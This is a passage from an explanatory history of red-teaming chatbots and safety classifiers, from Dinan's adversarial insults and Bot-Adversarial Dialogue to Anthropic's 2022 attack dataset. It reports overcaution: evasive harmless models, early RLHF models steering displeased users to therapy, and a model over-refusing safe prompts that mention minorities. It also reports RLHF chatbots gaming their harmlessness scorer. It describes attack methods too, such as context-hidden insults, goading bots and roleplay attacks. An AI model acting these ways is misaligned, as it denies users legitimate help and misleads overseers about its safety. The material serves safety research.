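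So a classifier can get better at both. The twins probably contributed to the improvement, but the later rounds also added thousands of other entries. The test may also slightly overstate the improvement, since the annotators' instructions covered many of the weaknesses HateCheck tests for.

### Insults that need a conversation

After three rounds with single messages, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a conversation between two strangers and asked them to write the next message. The message had to fool both the original classifier and the one trained after round 3. The workers' average score went back up to 2.89 out of 5.

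Workers could now insult someone without using offensive language. In one conversation, a person mentioned liking to read, and the worker replied that menus didn't count. In another, the person worked at a petrol station, and the worker talked about needing to follow a dream to avoid working at a petrol station. The attacks also became shorter, averaging 37 characters, down from 46 in the third round. The classifier had learned to classify one message at a time, and most of these messages would be fine by themselves.

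The exact size of the rebound is uncertain. Dinan and colleagues also report that 77% of messages got past both classifiers in this setting. With two tries per point, that rate should have produced a score of about 4.7, so at least one of the two figures must have a different basis from those for the earlier rounds. Both figures show that the workers found this setting easier than round 3.

The researchers collected 3,000 of these attacks and trained new classifiers on them, with and without the preceding conversation. Including the conversation raised F1 from 59.0 to 66.4, averaged over five training runs, when the input marked where the conversation ended and the message to be judged began. Without the marking, the gain was only 3.7 points. The simpler model, which averages word vectors, got worse when the conversation was included. Its F1 dropped from 37.1 to 23.6, presumably because it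 mixed the insult with everything said before it.

Dinan and colleagues concluded that offensive language in a conversation "critically depends on the dialogue context". Pavlopoulos and colleagues found much less dependence in ordinary comments. They gave the same 250 Wikipedia comments to two groups of crowdworkers, but only one group could see the previous comment and the discussion's title. The label changed for 13 comments, or about 5%. They also trained several types of classifiers with and without context, and found no evidence that context helped. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) suggests that a benefit may be visible only on posts whose meaning depends on what came before.

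These results are compatible. Dinan's workers had a reason to hide their insults in the conversation, and every message in their collection had already fooled a classifier that judged each message on its own. People who lose their temper on Wikipedia rarely hide their insults this way. A forum that mostly deals with ordinary rudeness may gain little from a classifier that uses context, but a system that expects determined attackers needs one.

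### How far the results go

Three rounds are too few to show what happens when the process continues for much longer. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on a different task, deciding whether a statement follows from a paragraph. They tested their models on questions that experts wrote without trying to fool any model. For the first four rounds, ordinary examples produced the most accurate model. By the end, the model trained on attacks against a regularly updated target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples. Nobody has shown that offensive language works the same way, but if it does, Dinan and colleagues stopped before the method's main benefit appeared. Even after 20 rounds, Wallace and colleagues' best model was right 84% of the time, compared with 93% for people. Each attack also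 cost about twice as much to collect as an ordinary example.

The tests were also small, with only 100 attacks from each round. The final classifier caught half of the third-round attacks, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. That margin hardly affects the comparison with the standard model's 8%, but it matters a lot for smaller differences, such as the rise in recall on second-round attacks from 57% to 59%, or two messages, after the third round of repair.

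Vidgen and colleagues found that their classifier did substantially worse on entries by annotators whose work it hadn't trained on, so it had partly learned individual people's habits. Dinan and colleagues don't describe reserving a separate group of workers to write the test, so some of their final classifier's score may also come from having trained on the same people's tricks.

A better language model helped with these attacks at least as much as extra rounds might have. *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) used the data Dinan and colleagues had published to adapt PaLM, a much larger model from Google. With 2,000 training examples instead of 24,000, the adapted model raised F1 from 67 to 91 on the single-message attacks and from 66 to 81 on those in conversations. PaLM had become very good at recognising the 2019 attacks, but no worker had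 tried to fool it, so it may still have been vulnerable to new ones.

Each message is labelled only offensive or safe, so the joke about menus counts as much as a racist threat. In the hand-labelled samples, bullying made up 60% of the ordinary messages but only 28% of the first-round attacks, while messages about legally protected groups rose from 16% to 25%. The classifiers therefore faced a different mix of offences as well as subtler wording, and an overall F1 can't show which kinds of offence they got better at catching. The worker who wrote an attack also decided that it was offensive. Dinan and colleagues had two people check every safe message but describe no such check for the attacks, although Ettinger and colleagues had recommended one two years earlier.

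Finally, the workers knew they were playing a game. They had two tries at each point, were often given a topic such as bowling, and had no victim or audience. The trolls who attacked Tay had as many tries as they liked, swapped ideas on 4chan, and could watch the results spread across Twitter, so they would probably have found attacks that these workers didn't. Most abusive people online just swear at someone without trying to beat a classifier, and the original classifier was already fairly good at catching that.

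## 2020 to 2021: Crowdworkers attack the chatbot itself

In 2019, crowdworkers tried to get insults past a classifier, without talking to a chatbot. In 2020, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a bot and try to make it say something offensive, much as Tay's attackers had done. The researchers used the transcripts to fix the bot and called the method Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.

In each conversation, the crowdworker went first and each side sent seven messages. The researchers asked workers to talk naturally while goading the bot into an unsafe reply. After each reply, the worker guessed how much of the population would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or at least half. Three other crowdworkers then labelled every message, including the first worker's, as safe or as hate speech, a personal attack, profanity or some other offence. The researchers removed any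 of these raters who got fewer than 70% right on a test of at least ten questions.

A revised version of the work, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), explains how the researchers combined the judgments. A bot's reply counted as offensive if at least half of its raters called it unsafe, or if the chat partner alone guessed that at least half the population would. A reply could therefore enter the dataset as offensive even if all three outside raters had thought it was fine. The partner's judgment counted for more because people usually pay more attention to a conversation they are having than to one they are reading. Agreement on whether a message was offensive was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is moderate and typical for this kind of labelling.

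### How this differs from attacking a classifier

This time the bot, not the worker, had to write the offensive message, so a worker could win with a perfectly polite question.

Judging the attacks also became harder. A classifier labels each message, but a chatbot's reply has no label, so at least four people had to judge each one. This was expensive, but it provided the outside check that the 2019 attacks had lacked.

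The new dataset also includes the failures. It has 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the bots wrote about a third of those, so roughly a quarter of the bots' replies are offensive. But 79% of the conversations contain at least one offensive reply. The attack success rate is therefore about 25% if one counts replies and 79% if one counts conversations.

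Most workers attacked by being offensive themselves. In 42% of conversations, they sent at least three offensive messages or inappropriate questions. Bots answered offensive messages offensively about a third of the time, compared with 12.9% for safe messages. The safe messages that drew offensive replies may still be more useful to a developer, because a filter on user messages can't catch them.

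The workers attacked ten chatbots, mostly versions of Facebook's own BlenderBot, which had 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Facebook had trained it first on Reddit and then on friendlier conversations between crowdworkers. The share of offensive replies ranged from 9.9% for a version with a safety classifier to 89.5% for a small model that the researchers had set to a hostile style.

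Xu and colleagues warn against ranking the bots by these figures, because the workers' skill and experience varied during data collection. A version of BlenderBot that avoided gendered words gave offensive replies 40% of the time, compared with 29% for the plain version. When the researchers later gave both versions the same conversations, the two versions did equally well.

### Putting a classifier in front of the chatbot

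The main fix was a two-stage design. The chatbot writes a reply, and a separate safety classifier checks both the user's message and the reply. If the classifier flags either one, the program replaces the reply with "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and suggests one of 1,087 harmless topics at random. In one test conversation, the user described stealing from people in the park. Plain BlenderBot replied that this sounded like a lot of fun and asked about pets, while the two-stage version suggested talking about Cheetos.

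The researchers also measured how engaging the chatbots were, because a chatbot that changed the subject after every message would be safe but useless. They showed crowdworkers two friendly conversations, each with a different bot, and asked, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"

For the safety test, they set aside 180 of the adversarial conversations, had every chatbot write the next reply, and asked three people to judge each reply.

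| Chatbot | Acceptable replies under attack | Changes of subject in friendly chat | Preferred to plain BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0% | – | – |
| With the 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% | 55% |
| With a better classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
| With a classifier trained on the new attacks | 94.4% | 0.3% | 47% |
| With a classifier for sensitive topics only | 73.3% | 8.0% | 37% |
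| With the new-attack and topic classifiers | 96.6% | 4.8% | 51% |

Plain BlenderBot gave 99 acceptable replies out of 180. The 2019 classifier added about 42. The better classifier, trained on the same sort of data but built on a stronger language model, added another 16, and training on the new attacks added 13 more. So most of the improvement was available before anyone had attacked a chatbot. But the new data nearly eliminated the worst failures. The share of replies that most people would consider unsafe fell from 12.2% for plain BlenderBot to 0.6%, or from 22 replies to one.

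Training on friendly conversations improved BlenderBot's replies in ordinary chat but not under attack. In ordinary chat, an automatic classifier flagged 1.8% of its replies, compared with 8.1% for a version trained only on Reddit. Under attack, the two versions did about equally badly, with 55.0% and 57.2% of replies acceptable. Microsoft had made a similar discovery with Tay, after taking XiaoIce's uneventful record as a guide to how Tay would behave.

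The topic classifier steered the bot away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex, much as Microsoft had done with Zo, and people clearly liked the bot less than plain BlenderBot. When the bot had a safety classifier as well, they liked it about as much as plain BlenderBot, a result Xu and colleagues couldn't explain. None of the other preferences in the table differs significantly from an even split.

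That result favors the best safety classifier, but the classifier changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies in friendly chat, so people were comparing two nearly identical chatbots. The comparison doesn't show how the bot would seem to someone who wanted to talk about being bullied and was repeatedly offered another topic, such as snacks.

### What the 94.4% measures

The test conversations came from the same collection process as the training data. The researchers took 30 from each of the six bots that workers had attacked most. No conversation appeared in both sets, but the instructions and bots were the same, and probably many of the workers were too. The classifier trained on the new attacks therefore had thousands of similar conversations in its training data, while the others had none. It scored an F1 of 80.8 at labelling messages from the new dataset, and the next best classifier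 scored 61.5.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. They also argue that it should carry over to real use to some extent, because the test consists of people talking to bots and was the closest they had to real use. They attribute most of the advantage to the data being adversarial. A classifier trained on the same messages without the preceding conversation scored 78.3, so the context added only 2.5 points.

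The test also couldn't adapt to the repaired chatbot, because workers had written its 180 conversations to trip up ten other bots. Fresh attackers could have looked for the chatbot's new weaknesses, as the 2019 workers did after each repair, and would very likely have pushed its score below 94.4%.

The crowdworkers might not have needed much ingenuity. When a user asked the repaired bot whether it had a least favourite country, it still answered that it lived in the United States and hated it there.

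Xu and colleagues note that their labels may miss what offends a minority, because the raters were all English speakers in the United States and the labels depend on several of them agreeing. The researchers also ask whether a 5.6% failure rate under attack is acceptable for a public chatbot, but they don't answer the question. The answer depends partly on how often the public will attack, which the rate doesn't measure.

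### Training safety into the model

A separate classifier takes extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove the classifier. Xu and colleagues therefore tried to build safe behaviour into the chatbot itself, which they called "baking in" safety.

The researchers used a safety classifier to find training examples in which the last message or the reply was offensive, and replaced the reply with a change of subject. Deleting these examples would have left BlenderBot unprepared for abuse, and since it often copied what users wrote, it might have copied the abuse too. After training on the edited examples, the chatbot could change the subject without the classifier.

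The best built-in version gave acceptable replies to 78.3% of the test conversations, compared with 83.9% for a two-stage system using the same classifier. On 180 abusive Wikipedia comments that were not written to trick a chatbot, the built-in version did best, and the two-stage systems scored about 98%. A developer who tested only with ordinary abuse would therefore have chosen the weaker defence against attackers.

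The built-in version may have done so well on Wikipedia's comments by changing the subject far too often. It rarely did so in friendly conversations, but when the researchers gave it conversations from Reddit, it changed the subject 53% of the time according to the 2020 paper and 94% according to the 2021 one. A standard classifier flagged only 16.5% of people's own replies in those conversations. The chatbot seems to have learned partly to avoid anything that sounded like Reddit.

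### What made crowdworkers better at it

Xu and colleagues also studied the crowdworkers to learn how to collect attacks more efficiently. They used logistic regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much each of several factors changed the chance that someone would judge a message unsafe. The factors included the bot, the instructions, how far the conversation had gone, and how many conversations the worker had already done.

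Many workers began by swearing at the bot, which existing classifiers already caught. The researchers therefore wrote new instructions that suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics. Each factor in the regression has a coefficient, and the chance of an unsafe reply depends on their sum:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

For the chat partner's own judgments, the starting value is −2.04, which gives a chance of 1/(1 + e^2.04), or about 11.5%. The new instructions add 0.70, which raises the value to −1.34 and the chance to 1/(1 + e^1.34), or about 21%. These percentages are for a reference case in which all the other factors are zero, so they don't predict the rate in any particular conversation. But the new instructions roughly double the odds, whatever the other factors are.

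The workers' own messages became less offensive at the same time. In the reference case, the chance that raters found a worker's message unsafe fell from about 41% to 33%.

The outside raters saw a much smaller improvement in the attacks. For their judgments of the bots' replies, the starting value was −3.06 and the new instructions added only 0.19, which raises the chance of success from about 4.5% to 5.4%. Perhaps a clumsy answer about a sensitive topic bothers the person who asked more than it bothers a bystander, or perhaps the new instructions also made workers quicker to claim a success. The workers' own scores suggest that the instructions nearly doubled the success rate, while the outside raters' judgments suggest an increase of about a fifth. The dataset still has some of this problem, because a chat partner's strongest rating was enough to label a reply offensive. Later researchers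 have more directly studied what to tell red-teamers.

Workers also succeeded more often as a conversation went on. Each further message added 0.14 to the log-odds of an unsafe reply, so the odds were about five times as high for the bot's last reply as for its first. Xu and colleagues think workers were discovering their particular bot's weaknesses. That is plausible, but the workers' own messages also became more offensive, and offensive messages drew more offensive replies, so this escalation may explain some of the increase.

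Practice also helped. Going by the outside raters' judgments, each previous conversation added 0.04 to a worker's log-odds of success, so the odds roughly doubled after 20 conversations.

Some of the most productive workers had been good from the start. To separate talent from practice, the researchers looked only at each worker's first conversation. Workers who later returned had drawn more unsafe replies in that conversation than those who never returned. Presumably people who discovered they could trick the bot enjoyed it, or at least found it an easy way to earn money, and the others left.

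Xu and colleagues recommend making conversations long enough for workers to find a winning strategy, and letting workers repeat the task so that the skilled ones stay. This is sensible advice for collecting training data, but it also means that a few enthusiasts can supply a large share of the attacks, and the classifier may learn their personal habits, as Vidgen's did. The same policy would distort an estimate of how often ordinary users will get unsafe replies, because the sample would gradually fill with experts.

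### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

Facebook published the data, which other researchers later used to start automated red-teaming. In 2021, Dinan and colleagues turned the 180 test conversations into a quick automatic check for new chatbots, with software instead of people judging the replies. The three software tools between them flagged only 23% of plain BlenderBot's replies, while human judges had found 45% unacceptable in the same conversations. In a separate check on 500 messages from the dataset, the best tool found 49% of the unsafe ones and a list of offensive words found 7%.

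The company, by then called Meta, released a much larger chatbot to adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet. BlenderBot 2 had built-in safety, but the researchers returned to a separate classifier for the new version because their tests had shown it to be safer. They trained the classifier partly on the attacks from 2019 and 2020. They also added both a list of risky words and prepared messages for subjects such as self-harm.

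Users could mark a reply as rude or inappropriate, and in early data they marked 0.16% of the large model's replies, or about 15 out of 9,197. The true rate was probably higher, because most people don't bother to report bad replies. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 228,000 conversations between the public and the bot in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. Users had marked about 0.1% of the bot's replies as inappropriate, while crowdworkers judged 1.1% of a sample to be inappropriate. The users' reports weren't very reliable either, since crowdworkers thought 46% of the replies reported as inappropriate were good.

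Meta wanted to train later versions on these conversations, which raised Tay's problem of learning from people who want the bot to be vile. BlenderBot 3 didn't update itself as it talked. The researchers planned to retrain it on large batches of conversations, so they had time to remove bad data first. This filtering was necessary because crowdworkers judged 31% of the public's messages to be bad, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate.

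In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues looked for ways to tell "helpers" from "trolls". They divided messages from the 2019 dataset among imaginary users, some of whom gave false labels. A safety classifier trained on helpers' labels alone had an error rate of 4%. When half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate rose to 31%.

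Their best method trains classifiers on part of the data and uses them to check the labels in the rest. If a user's labels disagree with the predictions too often, the method discards everything from that user. It then discards any remaining labels that disagree. This reduced the error rate to 12%, compared with 19% for checking each label separately and 8% for removing every false label with perfect knowledge. The method works because trolls tend to give false labels repeatedly, so a message that looks harmless becomes suspicious when its author has given many bad labels.

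The method failed against what Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", who send only subtly offensive messages and label them all safe. Its error rate against them was 28%, compared with 21% for ordinary training. This weakness matters because subtle offence is what people had learned to produce in the attacks of 2019 and 2020. However, on a small sample of real BlenderBot 3 conversations, a related method that considered a user's other messages detected trolls better than one that judged each message alone.

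In June 2023, Meta's researchers introduced BlenderBot 3x, which was trained on the public's conversations with BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The conversations also show how differently the public behaves from paid attackers. About a quarter of them counted as adversarial, meaning that a classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. Crowdworkers found 2.4% of BlenderBot 3's replies in those conversations inappropriate, while the best-protected bot in the 2020 collection had given offensive replies 9.9% of the time. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because BlenderBot 3 was a newer bot with a better classifier. But many of its hostile users were probably just being rude, while the 2020 crowdworkers had instructions, practice and a reason to keep trying.

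## 2022: Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

In 2020, Facebook's crowdworkers attacked chatbots with at most 2.7 billion parameters. The AI company Anthropic then tried a similar method on models with up to 52 billion. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes 38,961 attacks that 324 crowdworkers made between November 2021 and June 2022. The researchers wanted to know which safety methods made a model harder to attack, and whether the model's size made a difference.

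All the workers were in the United States. Anthropic recruited 307 through Amazon Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so they made at least California's minimum wage of $15. The freelancers earned $20 an hour. Of the 115 people who answered a demographic survey, about two-thirds had a degree, twice the national share, and nobody reported an age under 25.

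Anthropic told the workers to "make the AI behave badly" and gave them a few example topics, but deliberately didn't define harm. Before each attack, workers briefly described their plan. Anthropic also asked them to stay on one topic and avoid obvious profanity, which many of Facebook's workers had tried first.

At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that reply. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). By their own ratings, workers succeeded about 35% of the time.

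Showing two replies per turn gave the workers twice as many chances to get a harmful one, which made the models look worse than they would in an ordinary chat. If each reply has a 10% chance of being harmful, someone who sees one reply in each of four turns has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of getting at least one harmful reply. With two replies per turn, the chance is 57% (1 − 0.9⁸).

### From the workers' choices to a safer chatbot

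Each choice between two replies was also a piece of training data. Ganguli and colleagues used these choices to train a harmlessness model, which reads a conversation and gives the chatbot's reply a score. Higher scores mean less harm. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same models in more detail and give the formula that turns two scores into a prediction:

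chance that people prefer reply A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. A two-point lead raises the prediction to 88%. Because a chatbot can be harmless by refusing to do anything, the researchers also trained the model on separate choices about which reply was more helpful.

The workers attacked four types of chatbot, without knowing which one they were talking to:

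- **Plain:** a general language model that had seen one example conversation, so that it would respond like a chatbot.
- **Prompted:** the same model with 14 example conversations, in which an assistant is helpful, honest and harmless.
- **Rejection sampling:** the prompted model writes 16 replies, the harmlessness model scores them all, and the worker sees only the best two.
- **RLHF:** further training teaches the prompted model to write replies that the harmlessness model scores highly.

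Rejection sampling takes little computing to set up but a lot to run, because the chatbot has to generate 16 replies each time it answers. RLHF takes a lot of computing during training and little afterwards.

Each type of model came in three sizes. The 52-billion-parameter prompted model received nearly half of the attacks because the researchers needed those attacks to train the harmlessness model.

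| Parameters | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

### Which models held up

Ganguli and colleagues measured the attacks' success by the workers' own ratings and by the harmlessness model's score for the worst reply in each conversation. Rejection sampling did best on the workers' ratings. It also did well on the harmlessness score, although the largest RLHF model equalled it. Both methods still produced some very harmful replies.

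The 14 example conversations made no clear difference on either measure. This surprised the researchers, because the same prompt had made models less toxic in their earlier work, especially at 52 billion parameters. That work had used RealToxicityPrompts, a fixed list of text openings for a model to continue, whereas the crowdworkers tried something else when the model behaved well. In 2020, Facebook's researchers had seen a similar gap between ordinary abuse and deliberate attack.

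Ganguli and colleagues lead with the finding that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types didn't. But this trend appears only in the harmlessness scores. The workers' own ratings show no clear trend with size for any model type.

The harmlessness score is hard to interpret for the RLHF models because they were trained to raise it. A larger model might score higher because it is safer, or only because it is better at raising the score. Bai and colleagues tested for this problem by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate scoring model on each half. They trained chatbots to score well on the first model and checked the results with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the first model's scores were higher, so some of the chatbots' later gains were specific to the model they were trained on.

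Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case of the uneven judging they warn about. Two automatic judges often misclassified a safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models.

There are still good reasons to take the scores seriously. They generally fell as the workers' ratings of success rose, although with a lot of scatter. The scoring model also gave lower scores to replies that people had labelled harmful in Facebook's dataset, which it hadn't trained on. And Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers judged RLHF models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness to be much less harmful than ones trained only for helpfulness. So RLHF probably made the models safer, but it's doubtful whether it worked better on larger models.

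Chance alone probably doesn't explain why the workers' ratings fail to show the trend. Each RLHF model received at least 2,292 attacks, so its average rating should be accurate to within about 0.1 on the five-point scale, or somewhat worse because the same people made many of the attacks. But workers may have adjusted their standards. Someone who had spent four turns failing to get a harmful reply might rate a mildly rude one as a great success, which would hide a real improvement. The trend may well be real, but people's judgments don't confirm it.

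### Safe because evasive

Ganguli and colleagues thought that the rejection sampling models tended to be harmless by being evasive. A set of 16 replies often includes one that avoids the question, and the harmlessness model had learned to score such replies highly.

The RLHF models behaved the same way. Bai and colleagues report that many early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They blame this partly on how they collected the data. Workers always continued from the more harmful reply, so the conversations got worse as they went on, and the training data had plenty of examples of what not to say but few good answers to harmful requests. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a chatbot that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it. They got better results by training on more requests for ordinary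 help. They also planned to have workers choose the best reply in future, though workers in early trials got confused when they had to provoke harm and reward harmlessness at the same time.

Anthropic's later paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) puts it more bluntly: the crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness as a response to harmful inputs.

An outside audit suggests that the models had few good examples to learn from. Anthropic published the workers' comparisons along with those about helpfulness, and for *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read about 4,200 of the replies that counted as the harmless choice. They found only 11.8% acceptable, meaning the chatbot refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7%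 were harmful but had counted as the harmless choice because the alternative was worse.

The auditors then trained three small, older models on the data to see what they would learn. A version of GPT-2 refused 61% of unsafe requests, compared with almost none when trained only on the helpfulness data, but it also refused 34% of safe ones. It refused 92% of harmless prompts containing the term "African American" and 20% of those containing "older". Words for some minorities, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", appear more often in the attacks than in the helpful conversations, so a model can learn to treat the word itself as a sign that a request is unsafe. When the auditors removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms, refusals of harmless prompts fell for almost all the groups.

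Larger models might learn subtler lessons from the same data. Each reply in the audit also had only one reader, who was one of the auditors. But the figures fit Bai and colleagues' own account of what went wrong, and developers had used the dataset to train more than 200 models by the time of the audit.

### Fifty people and a template

About 80% of the attacks came from about 50 of the workers. Some workers were also much better at attacking than others. Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for these differences statistically and found that their comparisons between models still held. The adjustment can't make the attacks more varied, though, so a classifier trained on this data will mostly learn the habits of about 50 people.

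Some workers used templates, sending the same request for an insult again and again and changing only the target and the first letter of the insult. This is sensible when workers are paid per set of conversations, but it adds to the number of attacks without revealing much new about the model.

The choices between replies had problems too. Bai and colleagues checked their workers' writing but not their labelling, because they expected people who had interesting conversations to be good judges as well. When the researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance.

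The dataset has fairly little information about what kinds of harm the workers were trying to elicit. Reviewers tagged a sample by topic, and the most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating. Attacks aimed at non-violent wrongdoing succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. "Other" was also a common tag, even though the reviewers had 20 tags to choose from. According to *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024), only 742 of the published attacks, or about 2%, have tags.

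### Did the attack succeed?

To find out whether other people would agree with the workers' ratings, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale from 0 to 4. Half were with the largest prompted model and half with the largest RLHF model. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for three or more raters that corrects for lucky agreement:

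kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the raters always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.32 across the original worker and the three reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes (3 or 4) and no (0 to 2).

To interpret the kappa of 0.49, suppose that raters say yes to 35% of attacks. Two people who answered at random in those proportions would both say yes 12% of the time (0.35²) and both say no 42% of the time (0.65²), so they would agree on about 54.5% of attacks. A kappa of 0.49 means that real raters close 49% of the gap between 54.5% and 100%, so they would agree on about 77% of attacks and disagree on the other 23% about whether anything had gone wrong.

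The 0.32 figure is lower partly because Fleiss' kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as the same disagreement as a 0 and a 4, so a five-point scale gives people many more ways to disagree. Leaving out the worker who had made the attack raised the yes-or-no figure to 0.55. That worker knew the attack's purpose and had an interest in its success, while the reviewers had only the transcript. In Facebook's data, too, the person in the conversation had judged it differently from people who only read it.

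Part of the problem is that "success" can mean two things. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) separates whether the model did what the request asked from whether its answer could cause harm. A model that responds to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates has arguably complied, but nobody will believe the story. Anthropic's reviewers had to judge whether the worker got the assistant to "say something bad", which could mean either.

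Automated judges don't solve this. Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 replies from two of Meta's Llama models to eight commonly used automated judges. The judges were unanimous on 928 of the replies, but most of those were responses to attacks that had obviously failed. They disagreed about 39 of the 48 attacks that a human annotator counted as successful. One judge rated the older Llama model as more vulnerable, by 4.4% to 1.9%, and another rated the newer one as more vulnerable, by 7.7% to 3.5%. The human annotator found little difference between the two models.

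The success rate also depends on the cut-off. One of the judges used a scale from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% if a 3 or higher counted as a success but 1.3% if only a 5 did. Ganguli and colleagues reasonably counted a 3 as a success, but requiring at least a 4 would also be reasonable and could give a quite different rate.

Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left it to the judging software, and 23 gave none. The human labels in Wan and colleagues' own study came from one person, so they can be used for comparison but not treated as the truth.

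Bai and colleagues at Anthropic left harm undefined because they hoped that letting people follow their own intuitions would produce more varied data, and that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of careful checking. That is a good argument when the aim is discovery, since workers given a fixed definition might have looked only for the harms it covered. It works less well for training, because the harmlessness model has to turn all the workers' private definitions into one score. The data gives equal weight to very different conversations. Chehbouni and colleagues found that some workers had tried to provoke help with violent crimes, while others had talked about farts or asked what the chatbot would spell in alphabet soup.

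In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) propose a middle way, in which red-teamers look at what the model produces, then decide what counts as a failure, and only then attack. They tried this on GPT-3, with false statements as the target. After looking through its output, they decided that "true" and "false" weren't enough and added "neither" for opinions, vague claims and obscure facts. Even then, two people labelling the same statement agreed only 60.5% of the time, although one chose "true" and the other "false" for just 11.7% of statements.

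The third label was important. When the researchers trained a classifier on an existing set of true and false claims and used a program to search for prompts that would make GPT-3 generate false statements, the program mostly found prompts that produced toxic and violent text. This text was neither true nor false, but the classifier labeled it false. When the researchers used their own three labels, the program found prompts that produced political misinformation.

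### What the crowd missed

Nobody in the dataset tried to get the models to write harmful software, even though the models were trained partly on Python code. Ganguli and colleagues suggest they could have mentioned coding in the instructions or invited more experts. They had kept the instructions short to encourage creativity, and say they didn't know how to strike the right balance.

Anthropic's own staff also attacked the models informally and found successful types of attack that the crowd had missed. One type, which they called "roleplay attacks", worked on the RLHF model. The staff knew how their models worked and could pursue an idea for as long as they liked, while a crowdworker had a few turns with a model chosen at random and earned more by finishing quickly.

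The workers did ask about weapons and illegal drugs, but the answers were hard to judge without expertise. Someone who asks how to make a dangerous chemical and receives a confident list of steps will probably report a success, even though only a chemist can tell whether the steps would work. Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether their workers had this expertise, and suggested bringing in specialist organisations. Wan and colleagues had the same problem when labelling replies. An annotator who can program can check code, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

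False information caused similar trouble when workers tried to obtain personal details. The researchers found a group of 916 such attacks. Some of the addresses the models gave did not exist, but the researchers couldn't easily check details such as social security numbers. Before publishing the data, they removed everything their filter identified as possible personal information.

### Should Anthropic have published the attacks?

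Ganguli and colleagues list the arguments for and against releasing the data. It could help other researchers build safety classifiers, study what successful attacks look like, and develop automated red-teaming. Few groups could afford to collect it themselves, since the crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000. Facebook had also set a precedent by releasing a smaller dataset, which people had found useful.

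On the other hand, someone could use the data to train a deliberately harmful chatbot. The attacks might reveal weaknesses in products already in use, and the transcripts could upset people who read them. Some personal information might have got past the filter. The researchers also admit to a commercial worry that people would pick out the nastiest examples and give Anthropic bad press.

The risk of a harmful chatbot is real but probably small. Ganguli and colleagues point out that an independent researcher had already trained one, GPT-4chan, in June 2022 using posts from 4chan. Anyone who wants a hateful model already has plenty of hateful text to train it on. Publishing weaknesses is a more serious risk, because people can use a working attack that they couldn't have invented. This risk also grows as models become more capable, since a transcript with correct instructions for a weapon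 is much more dangerous than one with a convincing insult.

Anthropic published the attacks in August 2022 but did not release the harmlessness model. Before deciding, the researchers consulted academics and representatives of three companies deploying language models, who generally favoured publication. The researchers still felt that they had decided "in a vacuum" and called for a neutral forum where developers could discuss such questions. They also warned that most organisations have strong reasons to keep their findings private.

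The benefits of publishing are easier to see in hindsight. Chehbouni and colleagues could find the faults in the comparisons only because Anthropic had made them public. Those faults included refusals that affected minorities most. On balance, publishing was the right decision for these models, but it isn't a good guide to what a developer should do with attacks that extract dangerous technical knowledge.

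### Sparrow: one rule at a time

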